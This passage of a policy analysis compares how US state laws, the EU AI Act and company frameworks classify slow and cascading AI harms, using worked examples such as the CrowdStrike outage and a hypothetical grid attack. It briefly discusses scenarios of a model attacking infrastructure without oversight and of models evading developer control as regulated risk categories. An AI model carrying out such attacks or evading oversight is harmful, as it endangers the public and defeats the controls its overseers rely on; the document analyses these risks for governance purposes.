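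The argument depends heavily on how far people are protected by their government's need for their labour and taxes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most influential groups in many democracies, which suggests that votes alone can protect people. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no democracy has yet tried to protect a whole population whose labour nobody needs. It is also uncertain whether AI will replace people in nearly all roles. If some important work still required humans, they would keep some bargaining power. Oil-rich states, whose governments can often fund themselves without taxing citizens much, give the argument some support, but some of them are democracies.

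The table shows how both kinds of slow harm compare with the elements of the legal definitions and with two of OpenAI's criteria.

| Element | Erosion that ends in collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Single incident (US state laws) | Only the final shock | None |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (US state laws) | Only after the final shock | Perhaps never |
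| Listed conduct (US state laws) | Possibly in the final shock | No, if models do what people tell them |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (EU) | Doubtful, because older models contribute | Arguable, because replacing most workers takes very capable models |
| Impact on the EU market and spread along the value chain (EU) | Likely | Likely |
| Measurable by capability tests (OpenAI) | Doubtful | Doubtful |
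| Instantaneous or irremediable (OpenAI) | Yes, if the collapse is permanent | Yes, if the loss of influence is permanent |

Gradual disempowerment meets no element of the state definition but comes fairly close to meeting the EU's. It would harm society as a whole, and the most advanced models probably make it more likely. However, providers do not automatically have to include it on their lists of risks. Loss of control is one of the specified risks, but OpenAI describes that as an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, anyone could still switch off any particular model, but a company that did so would lose business to its competitors.

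Under OpenAI's criteria, the main obstacle to covering slowly accumulating harm is the difficulty of measuring it, not its speed. A company can test whether a model does an accountant's job, but no test before release can show whether accountants will have any political influence in 2040.

### Is there time to correct a slow harm?

The slowly accumulating harms described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues could weaken the voters, journalists and officials who are supposed to correct them. Many people would still leave these harms out of catastrophic-risk law, on the grounds that they develop slowly enough for society to respond. One good precedent is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, decades after companies had started selling them. However, those chemicals did not reduce governments' ability to ban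 them, as the harms described here could.

Suppose AI adds one unit of harm each year, and a government that makes a full effort can remove three units a year. If the government's capacity stays the same, delay does harm, but the government can still recover. After waiting ten years, it faces ten units of harm, which it reduces by a net two units a year and eliminates in five years.

Now suppose the government's capacity to remove harm shrinks by a tenth every year because the institutions it relies on are getting weaker. If it starts after three years, it can still clear the backlog in about four more years. If it starts after four, it never clears the backlog. The policy would seem to be working in the fifth and sixth years, and over seven years it reduces the harm from four units to about 0.7. But by then the government can remove less than one unit a year, and the total starts to rise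 again. The deadline for starting therefore comes after the third year, even though the government could remove harm faster than it accumulates until the eleventh.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that capacity keeps falling even after the government acts. If early harm instead alarmed voters into funding stronger institutions, capacity would grow and there would be more time than calculated. So the reply about time is sound when harm leaves institutions intact, but much weaker when it damages them.

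OpenAI's actions in 2026 offer some evidence of how AI companies respond to sudden and slowly accumulating harm. In August, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system for its research. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI responded quickly, but it was responding to a clear event and a test result, and a slow harm may produce neither.

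Company standards can also weaken gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific over time without clearly justifying the change. Anthropic did explain a major change to its policy in 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones might set the pace of development. That reasoning may well be right, but it also reflects the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to make restraint difficult.

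### Attribution and other laws

Another reason to exclude slow harms is that nobody can trace them to one model. The state laws and the AI Act both place duties on the developer of a particular model, and it seems unfair to hold one company responsible for a change that dozens of companies and millions of customers caused together. If ten developers each contributed a tenth of the harm, each could truthfully say that society would be little better off without its model.

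This is a strong argument against liability but a weaker one against assessment. When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do, since its own release may add little risk if similar models have few safeguards. That is reasonable for one decision, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them is responsible for the total risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the industry's overall risk is limited. A regulator could ask several developers to estimate the absolute risks of their models, then add up the estimates without blaming any one developer for the total.

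Slow harms may also be better handled through labour, competition and election law, which apply to the harm itself. A legislature can fund retraining, a competition authority can block a merger, and an election regulator can limit campaign spending, all without identifying which AI model was involved. This approach is probably better for ordinary job losses and market concentration, because a developer's safety team has no special skill in either field.

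The approach works less well if the harms reinforce each other. A competition authority might see a merger that keeps prices low, a labour ministry might see workers who receive compensation, and an election regulator might see campaigns that obey the rules, while people's overall influence declines. These laws also depend partly on leverage that people could lose. Workers won many labour protections by threatening to strike, and that threat has little effect on an employer who doesn't need their labour.

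Governments could partly address this problem by deciding in advance what would count as a warning. For example, a government could track the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of tax revenue that comes from them, and commit to a public review if either fell by a set amount. Neither figure measures influence directly, and both can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. But officials would know when to act, which is otherwise unclear when harm accumulates slowly.

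## Harms that spread from one sector to another

Harm can also grow through a cross-sector cascade, in which it starts in one sector and spreads to others because the sectors depend on each other or on a shared supplier. In the invented January blackout, the attackers damaged only the electricity grid, but the harm reached water supplies, payments and hospitals. US state law and the EU AI Act both cover some harms of this kind, but neither requires the harm to spread between sectors.

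### Three routes between sectors

The blackout spread because sectors depend on each other's services. A water company needs electricity, and a shop needs a phone network to take card payments. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) warns that a failure of the AI running an energy grid or telecom network could quickly become a financial crisis by paralysing payments and trading. The report was written for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. When harm spreads through dependence, there is usually some time to respond, because phone masts have batteries and hospitals have generators.

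A shared supplier can remove that delay. If a bank, a hospital and a railway use different products built on the same AI model, and the model's provider releases a faulty version, all three could fail within minutes, even though none depends on the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Generators don't help, and neither does a second product that runs on the same model. A shared fault can also cause harm without stopping any service. Hacker and colleagues describe a leading language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

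Firms can also cause harm by making similar automated decisions at the same time, even if they have different suppliers and every system works. Suppose hospitals, supermarkets and phone companies let AI agents buy diesel for their generators. A storm warning arrives, and within a minute every agent orders three weeks' supply. Each order is sensible, but together they empty the depots, and the ambulances run out of fuel. Hacker and colleagues expect such herding when institutions use models with similar training data or designs. It already happens in finance, where automated trading can cause a "flash crash", a sudden plunge in prices like the one in US stock-index futures on 6 May 2010. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, AI could extend such crashes beyond high-frequency traders by making the rest of the financial system react faster.

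### Why spread is different from size

If five sectors (electricity, water, phones, banking and hospitals) each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01^5, or 10^-10. That is equivalent to once in ten billion years.

Suppose that a tenth of each sector's failures come from one shared cause, such as a fault in an AI model they all use. Safety engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. Each sector still has about a 1 per cent chance of failing, with 0.1 per cent from the shared cause and 0.9 per cent from the sector's own problems. The chance that all five fail is 0.001 + 0.009^5, which is almost exactly 0.001, or once in a thousand years.

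| Measure, per year | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed sectors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.00000001% | 0.1% |

If each failed sector costs $2 billion, the average loss is $100 million a year in both cases. A regulator who looked only at average losses would miss that the worst outcome has become ten million times more likely. Counting the years with any failure would show a slight improvement, because the failures now occur in fewer years.

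The calculation assumes that the shared cause always disables all five sectors, that all other failures are independent, and that no sector's failure brings down another. It also treats failures in the same year as simultaneous, which makes the independent case look worse than it is. The figure of a tenth is invented. The least realistic assumption is that costs add up, since a hospital without power is much worse off if the phones and the water have failed too. If a joint failure cost $40 billion instead of $10 billion, the average loss would reflect the shared cause, but it would rise by only 30 per cent, to $130 million a year.

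Improving reliability within each sector does little to reduce this kind of risk. If every sector halved the failures that come from its own problems, the expected number of failed sectors would fall from 0.05 to about 0.03, but the chance of all five failing would still be 0.001. Reducing that chance requires making the shared component more reliable or having fewer sectors depend on it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

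A common-cause failure that did not involve AI occurred on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers, and the computers that received it crashed and could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many large organisations relied on CrowdStrike, so airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters, shops and emergency call centres all had trouble on the same day. Airlines stopped flying because they used the same product as the banks, not because the banks had failed.

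Parametrix, a firm that models technology outages for insurers, estimated that the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion of this, banks $1.15 billion and airlines $860 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 per cent of the losses. It modelled these figures in the days after the outage and left out smaller companies and the rest of the world, so the total was probably higher.

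CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. About 97 per cent of the affected software was running again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered much sooner. The companies were all hit by the same update, but the size of each one's loss also depended on how well it had prepared.

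A faulty AI model might be easier to repair than a crashed computer. If customers reach the model over the internet, its provider can restore the previous version without sending anyone to their offices. But slightly wrong answers are less obvious than a crash and may go unnoticed for weeks. Customers would then have to find and correct the decisions they had based on those answers.

### Would an AI-caused outage count as catastrophic?

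If an AI agent at a similar company wrote the faulty update and sent it out without an engineer checking it, the update would very likely count as a single incident under the state laws. It is less clear whether the losses would meet the $1 billion test, because lost business probably does not count as property damage. Delta reported $380 million in lost revenue, mostly refunds and compensation to passengers, and $170 million in extra costs such as reimbursements and crew pay. None of that is property damage in the ordinary sense, though a lawyer could argue that money paid out is property lost.

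Damage to the computers themselves could also reach the $1 billion threshold. The state laws include damage to intangible property, which might include corrupted software. The threshold works out to about $118 for each of the 8.5 million machines, so the result could depend on how long technicians spent on each computer and whether their time counts as damage.

The definition's conduct requirement is a bigger obstacle. An honest mistake is not a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and an agent that releases an update as instructed has not evaded anyone's control. So the outage would fall outside the definition even if it destroyed $100 billion of property.

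The EU definition has a different gap, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Such an outage would clearly affect the EU market, and the faulty agent might be part of many companies' products. But people made the same kind of mistake in 2024 without AI, so the risk is specific to those capabilities only if the most advanced models make such outages considerably more likely or more damaging, perhaps because companies trust them to release software unsupervised. An accidental failure across many sectors can therefore fall outside both definitions.

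### Cyberattacks on infrastructure fit both categories

A deliberate attack is much easier to classify. The table applies each definition to a cyberattack on a power grid, first with people directing it and then with a model acting alone.

| Element | People direct the attack with a model's help | A model attacks without oversight |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (US states) | Met in a bad blackout | Met in a bad blackout |
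| Single incident (US states) | Met | Met |
| Listed conduct (US states) | Not met | Met |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (EU) | Met if weaker models would help much less | Met if weaker models could not do it |
| Impact on the EU market (EU) | Met, through harm to public safety and security | Met, through harm to public safety and security |
| Spread along the value chain (EU) | Met if products built on the model pass on its skill | Met if products built on the model pass on its skill |

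The unsupervised attack is therefore both a catastrophic and a systemic risk. The EU rules also cover the attack that people direct, but the state definition does not. In practice, EU providers have little room to dispute that the rules cover both attacks, because recital 110 mentions disruption of critical sectors and the Code of Practice lists cyber offence as one of its four specified risks.

State law also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material. A few years ago, a developer could reasonably have argued that the risk didn't meet this requirement, but that argument is much weaker now that OpenAI's Astra model has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

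Neither definition requires the harm to spread from the grid to hospitals and payments, though such spread can count toward meeting both. Under the US state laws, deaths in hospitals would count toward the total of 50 if they arose from the same attack, so a cascade makes the threshold easier to reach. Under the Code, cascading effects are a contributing characteristic, not an essential one.

### What financial authorities have found

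Banks and insurers have supervisors who already look for shared weaknesses, so most of the evidence on shared AI models comes from finance. In surveys by British regulators, the three most common AI model providers accounted for 18 per cent of those that firms named in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2024, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Among the financial firms surveyed for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 per cent used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's. The British and Cambridge surveys measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a trend. Many firms clearly use more than one provider, but that protects them only if they can quickly move important work from one to another.

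In the Cambridge survey, 48 per cent of regulators used OpenAI's models. A fault in those models could therefore affect both some banks and the officials who are supposed to notice the problem.

Heavy use of AI does not prove that a failure would be serious. British firms rated only about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material in 2024, and the FSB found that financial institutions still made limited use of generative AI in critical operations. But investors may already depend on generative AI more than these findings suggest. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

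For the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti and colleagues compared eleven existing features of AI with five sources of financial systemic risk, such as common exposures and a lack of substitutes. Concentration among providers and the use of similar models each worsened four of the five. The comparison shows which mechanisms are plausible but does not measure how strong they are. In one mechanism, people are slower to trust an algorithm than a person, tend to trust it blindly once they do, and abandon it quickly after seeing it fail. If many banks dropped the same model on the same day, the withdrawal could itself be a second shock.

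The FSB notes that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can reduce dependence on particular providers. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers can keep working when a supplier has an outage. But banks that use the same model still share its flaws and may still sell the same assets at the same time.

Central banks became more worried during 2026. At the end of August, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, finds that AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and is connecting institutions more deeply through shared technologies and providers.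 The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

The Bank of England is also concerned about how AI companies finance their expansion. The financing arrangements are increasingly complex and circular, so a fall in the value of these companies could spread to their lenders and investors even if every model worked perfectly. This is systemic risk in the older, financial sense, and tests of a model's capabilities would not detect it.

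The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial institutions withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once. That exercise seems especially useful, because failures with a shared cause would leave many institutions needing the same experts at the same time.

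Nobody has yet measured the financial equivalent of beta. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. There was little sign that they were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. The authorities' own surveys also generally left out AI providers, who know best which customers share a model.

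### What the EU's resilience laws cover

Three EU laws from 2022 require important organisations to prepare for disruption, whether or not AI causes it:

- The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. Organisations in these sectors must manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and report significant incidents.
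- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must test their systems and keep a register of their technology contracts, and EU supervisors directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical.
- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical and other non-cyber threats, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics, in 11 sectors. Governments must identify the organisations that provide essential services and assess how sectors depend on each other.

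DORA goes furthest in dealing with shared suppliers. Its first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models. Cecchetti and colleagues note more generally that the main AI developers lie outside the authority of financial supervisors.

These laws divide the problem by sector, while the AI Act divides it by model. Suppose a bank buys a fraud detector from one company, a hospital buys a scheduling tool from a second, and a grid operator buys a load forecaster from a third. All three products run on the same model. The financial supervisor, the health ministry and the energy regulator each see a different supplier, so each may believe its sector's supplier is independent of the others. The AI Office can ask the provider about the model's risks, but the provider may know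 only the three software companies, not their customers.

No single regulator sees the whole chain from the model through the products to the essential services that would stop, so officials can't estimate how many sectors would fail together. The critical-entities directive requires governments to study how sectors depend on each other, but a government that asks about electricity and water won't necessarily learn which AI model the software uses. A simple remedy would be for every sector's regulator to record the underlying model and cloud provider of each critical service in the same format, and to share the records. The FSB encourages more data sharing between national authorities, though mostly among those that supervise finance. A combined register would need strong protection, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

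Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about the effectiveness of 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing, depending on the risk, that this would be effective. The specialists assumed that companies would carry out each measure well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Fewer than 8 per cent of them worked in industry.

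### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which of their customers would fail together, but they usually estimate losses from past events, and no large AI disaster has occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty comes before calculating probabilities, because analysts have not imagined enough of the possible disasters. It proposes generating detailed scenarios and having underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate the losses.

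The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed copying the exercise for AI. Under a 2002 law, the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers. Each year, in what is known as a data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest of the relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. An outside organisation combines the answers and removes the insurers' names.

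The 2026 scenario resembles an AI disaster. In it, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, around the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud services return within 168 hours. Insurers work out the total loss and how much of it they, their competitors and the government would pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total loss exceeded $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism programme.

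In an AI version, insurers could estimate the cost of a widely used model failing in hospitals, banks and power companies for a week. This avoids the weakness of average losses, because the scenario assumes that the sectors fail together and insurers only have to estimate the cost. To do this properly, they would have to ask their customers which models they depend on, which would give them some of the information that regulators lack. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters.

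But to set a premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a scenario is as well as how much it would cost, and the data call does not supply that probability. Insurers also know most about the losses they cover, which were at most a fifth of the total in the CrowdStrike outage. They may be unable to cover the largest disasters at all. Before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

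Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that cascades are the hardest case, because one AI disaster could make others more likely and the damage could be global. They still favour trying, partly because many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. The fixed assumptions that make a scenario manageable can also remove the cascade from it. If a scenario assumes that cloud services return within a week, nobody has to estimate what happens when hospitals run out of supplies in the third week. A hospital insurer can't estimate that alone, because it depends on how long the power, phones and payments are down. The Treasury could hold a second round in which insurers see the combined results of the first and revise their estimates.

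## What duties follow from each classification

In both the US states and the EU, what a developer must do after finding a dangerous ability in a new model depends largely on how the law classifies the risk. The law may require the developer to run more tests, inform a regulator or hold back the release, or it may require nothing in particular.

### One risk under two sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in California and the EU. During testing, its engineers find that the model is very good at spotting flaws in the control software of power grids. It can't carry out an attack alone, because people have to choose the target and correct its mistakes. But a small group could use it to cause a blackout like the hypothetical one in January.

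In California this is probably not a catastrophic risk, because people would direct the attack. The company's safety framework has to cover unsupervised cyberattacks, but the company can truthfully report that the model can't carry one out. It doesn't have to assess or publish how the model helps human attackers. If its sales staff claim that the model is useless to hackers, the state's special ban on misleading statements probably doesn't apply, although general consumer law might.

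If an update lets the model run the whole attack by itself, the risk becomes catastrophic. The company then has to apply its framework to that risk and publish a summary of the results with the updated model. It can still release the model unless the framework rules that out.

In the EU, the update makes less difference. Cyber offence is a specified systemic risk under the Code of Practice whether or not people direct the attack. A signatory would have to test both versions, report on them to the AI Office, and hold back any version whose risk it judged unacceptable. The update might move the model into a higher systemic risk tier, with stronger safeguards.

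A risk outside the definition triggers none of the risk-specific duties, however much harm it might do. In California, the bank's credit-scoring tool that overcharged borrowers by $3 billion triggers none of them. In the EU, a provider that has considered discrimination and decided it isn't a systemic risk of its model doesn't have to test for it under these rules. A few duties apply to the model itself rather than to a particular risk. For example, every frontier developer in California must publish a new model's intended uses, and every provider in the EU's systemic-risk class must protect its model from theft.

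| | US state laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| Assessment | Catastrophic risks, by methods and thresholds the developer chooses | Systemic risks, by the Code's procedure or another that the provider can defend |
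| Publication | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks; full reports go to the AI Office |
| Outside review | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028; otherwise the developer decides | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test a model |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
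| Penalties | In California, up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the states require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the three state laws as concentrating on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For example, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, according to the text reproduced by AGORA. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight by staff.

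The developer must also comply with the framework it has written, which makes its promises legally binding. But the law sets no minimum for those promises. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

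Because a model can pose risks before release, while a company's own staff are using it, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which protects secrets but also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

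Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further than both on outside review by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps the commitments in its framework, but a good result means little if those commitments are weak.

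### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure both the model and the equipment it runs on. The biggest difference from the state laws is that the Act itself requires mitigation, whereas a Californian developer must mitigate a catastrophic risk only if its own framework commits it to do so.

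Under the Code of Practice, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a model report before releasing a model. The report explains why the provider considers the systemic risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also includes the provider's test results and any reports from outside evaluators. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

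Under Measure 4.2, a signatory commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards, limiting who can use the model or withdrawing it. It must then reassess the risks. No US state law contains a comparable commitment.

Measure 4.2 is a real limit, but each provider largely decides how strict it is. In the grid example, one company might accept a model that breaks into a well-defended test network in fewer than one in 100 attempts, while another might accept one in ten. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts would then be acceptable only at the second company. Both companies have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't specify a threshold.

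Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to challenge such judgements. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

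The Office began by sending providers formal requests for information in August. A provider can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, even if no investigation follows.

### Would a fine change a company's decision?

The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's for most frontier developers. It is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for one violation.

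Suppose skipping a required assessment would let the company release its model a month early and earn an extra $20 million. If the company considers only money and assumes any fine would be the maximum, skipping the assessment pays in the EU as long as the chance of a fine is below one in three. In California it pays even if the fine is certain, because the company would still keep $19 million.

This example leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility that a court finds several violations, and few companies would decide on financial grounds alone. Still, a penalty fixed in dollars deters less as the industry grows. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would charge up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, one violation lasting 60 days could cost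 as much as the EU's maximum fine in this example.

### Anthropic's draft bill

No state law lets officials stop a model because of a catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Anthropic has proposed criteria that closely resemble California's definition of catastrophic risk.

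Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could kill or seriously injure about 50 people or cause about $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

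Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as this didn't affect their independence. An evaluator that found such a danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

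Classification would therefore matter much more under the draft than it does in California, where it mostly determines what a company has to publish. A model outside the draft's definition could not be blocked this way. For example, if the bill copies California's requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight, a judge couldn't block a model that only helps people attack a grid, even if the attack would kill thousands.

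Any numerical threshold can be mocked for excluding harms just below it, as TechSpot does when it jokes that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. The exact figure may matter less than it seems. If a model broke into a copy of a utility's network in three out of ten attempts, nobody could work out from that result whether a real attack would kill 49 people or 51. The short list of dangers is a more serious weakness because it can exclude a very large harm completely.

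Another objection is that the process under the reported draft starts with an evaluator's finding. An evaluator that misses a danger, or doesn't want to lose a client, could leave officials with nothing to take to court. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which predates the draft, ARI accepts that private assessors might eventually do much of the checking but insists that the government must be able to act when they fail.

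*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open statement whose signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The quoted accusation is general and doesn't mention the draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" and said it represented proposals the company had been making openly since June. In that earlier framework, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts than others.

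The best argument for the draft is probably that it involves a judge, because a government that can block models without having to state its reasons can also punish a company it dislikes. Hashim and colleagues call the current executive branch "capricious" and note that Anthropic came into conflict with it earlier in 2026. Anthropic therefore has an interest in this protection, as do its competitors and customers. Involving a judge takes time, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within days when they have to.

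Congress could keep California's definition and attach different duties to it, as Trahan's bill shows. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the state's exclusions almost word for word. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether their safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is a stricter test than whether a company keeps its own promises. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to a cabinet secretary within 72 hours. In November, Trahan released a revised version that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors.

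### Grading models by hazard level

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned proposal from November, would replace a single threshold with a scale of hazard levels for AI. Federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy's laboratories, would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

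The idea comes from rules for dangerous materials. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that handles a mild bacterium needs few precautions, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed rooms and special suits. Similarly, a model that helps people find flaws in grid software might need restricted access, and one that can attack a grid alone might need much stronger protection against theft. A scale could cover both versions of the model in the example, while a rule based on California's definition might cover only the more dangerous one.

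Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and could check safeguards during development. Their work would be limited to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, the proposal would also require contractors to disclose known risks. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

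Unlike Anthropic's draft, the proposal doesn't explicitly let anyone block a release. Its hazard levels would determine which safeguards a company needs, and a company without them would presumably be breaking the law. But the text doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop the release or would have to ask a court to do so, which is a large gap in a plan meant to prevent disasters.

The proposal answers the objection that the federal government can't or shouldn't take on the problem by arguing that the government has managed other dangerous technologies. A wider coalition also supports the approach in principle. In September, ARI and other groups (2026), including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Their letter came before the proposal, so it doesn't endorse this particular plan.

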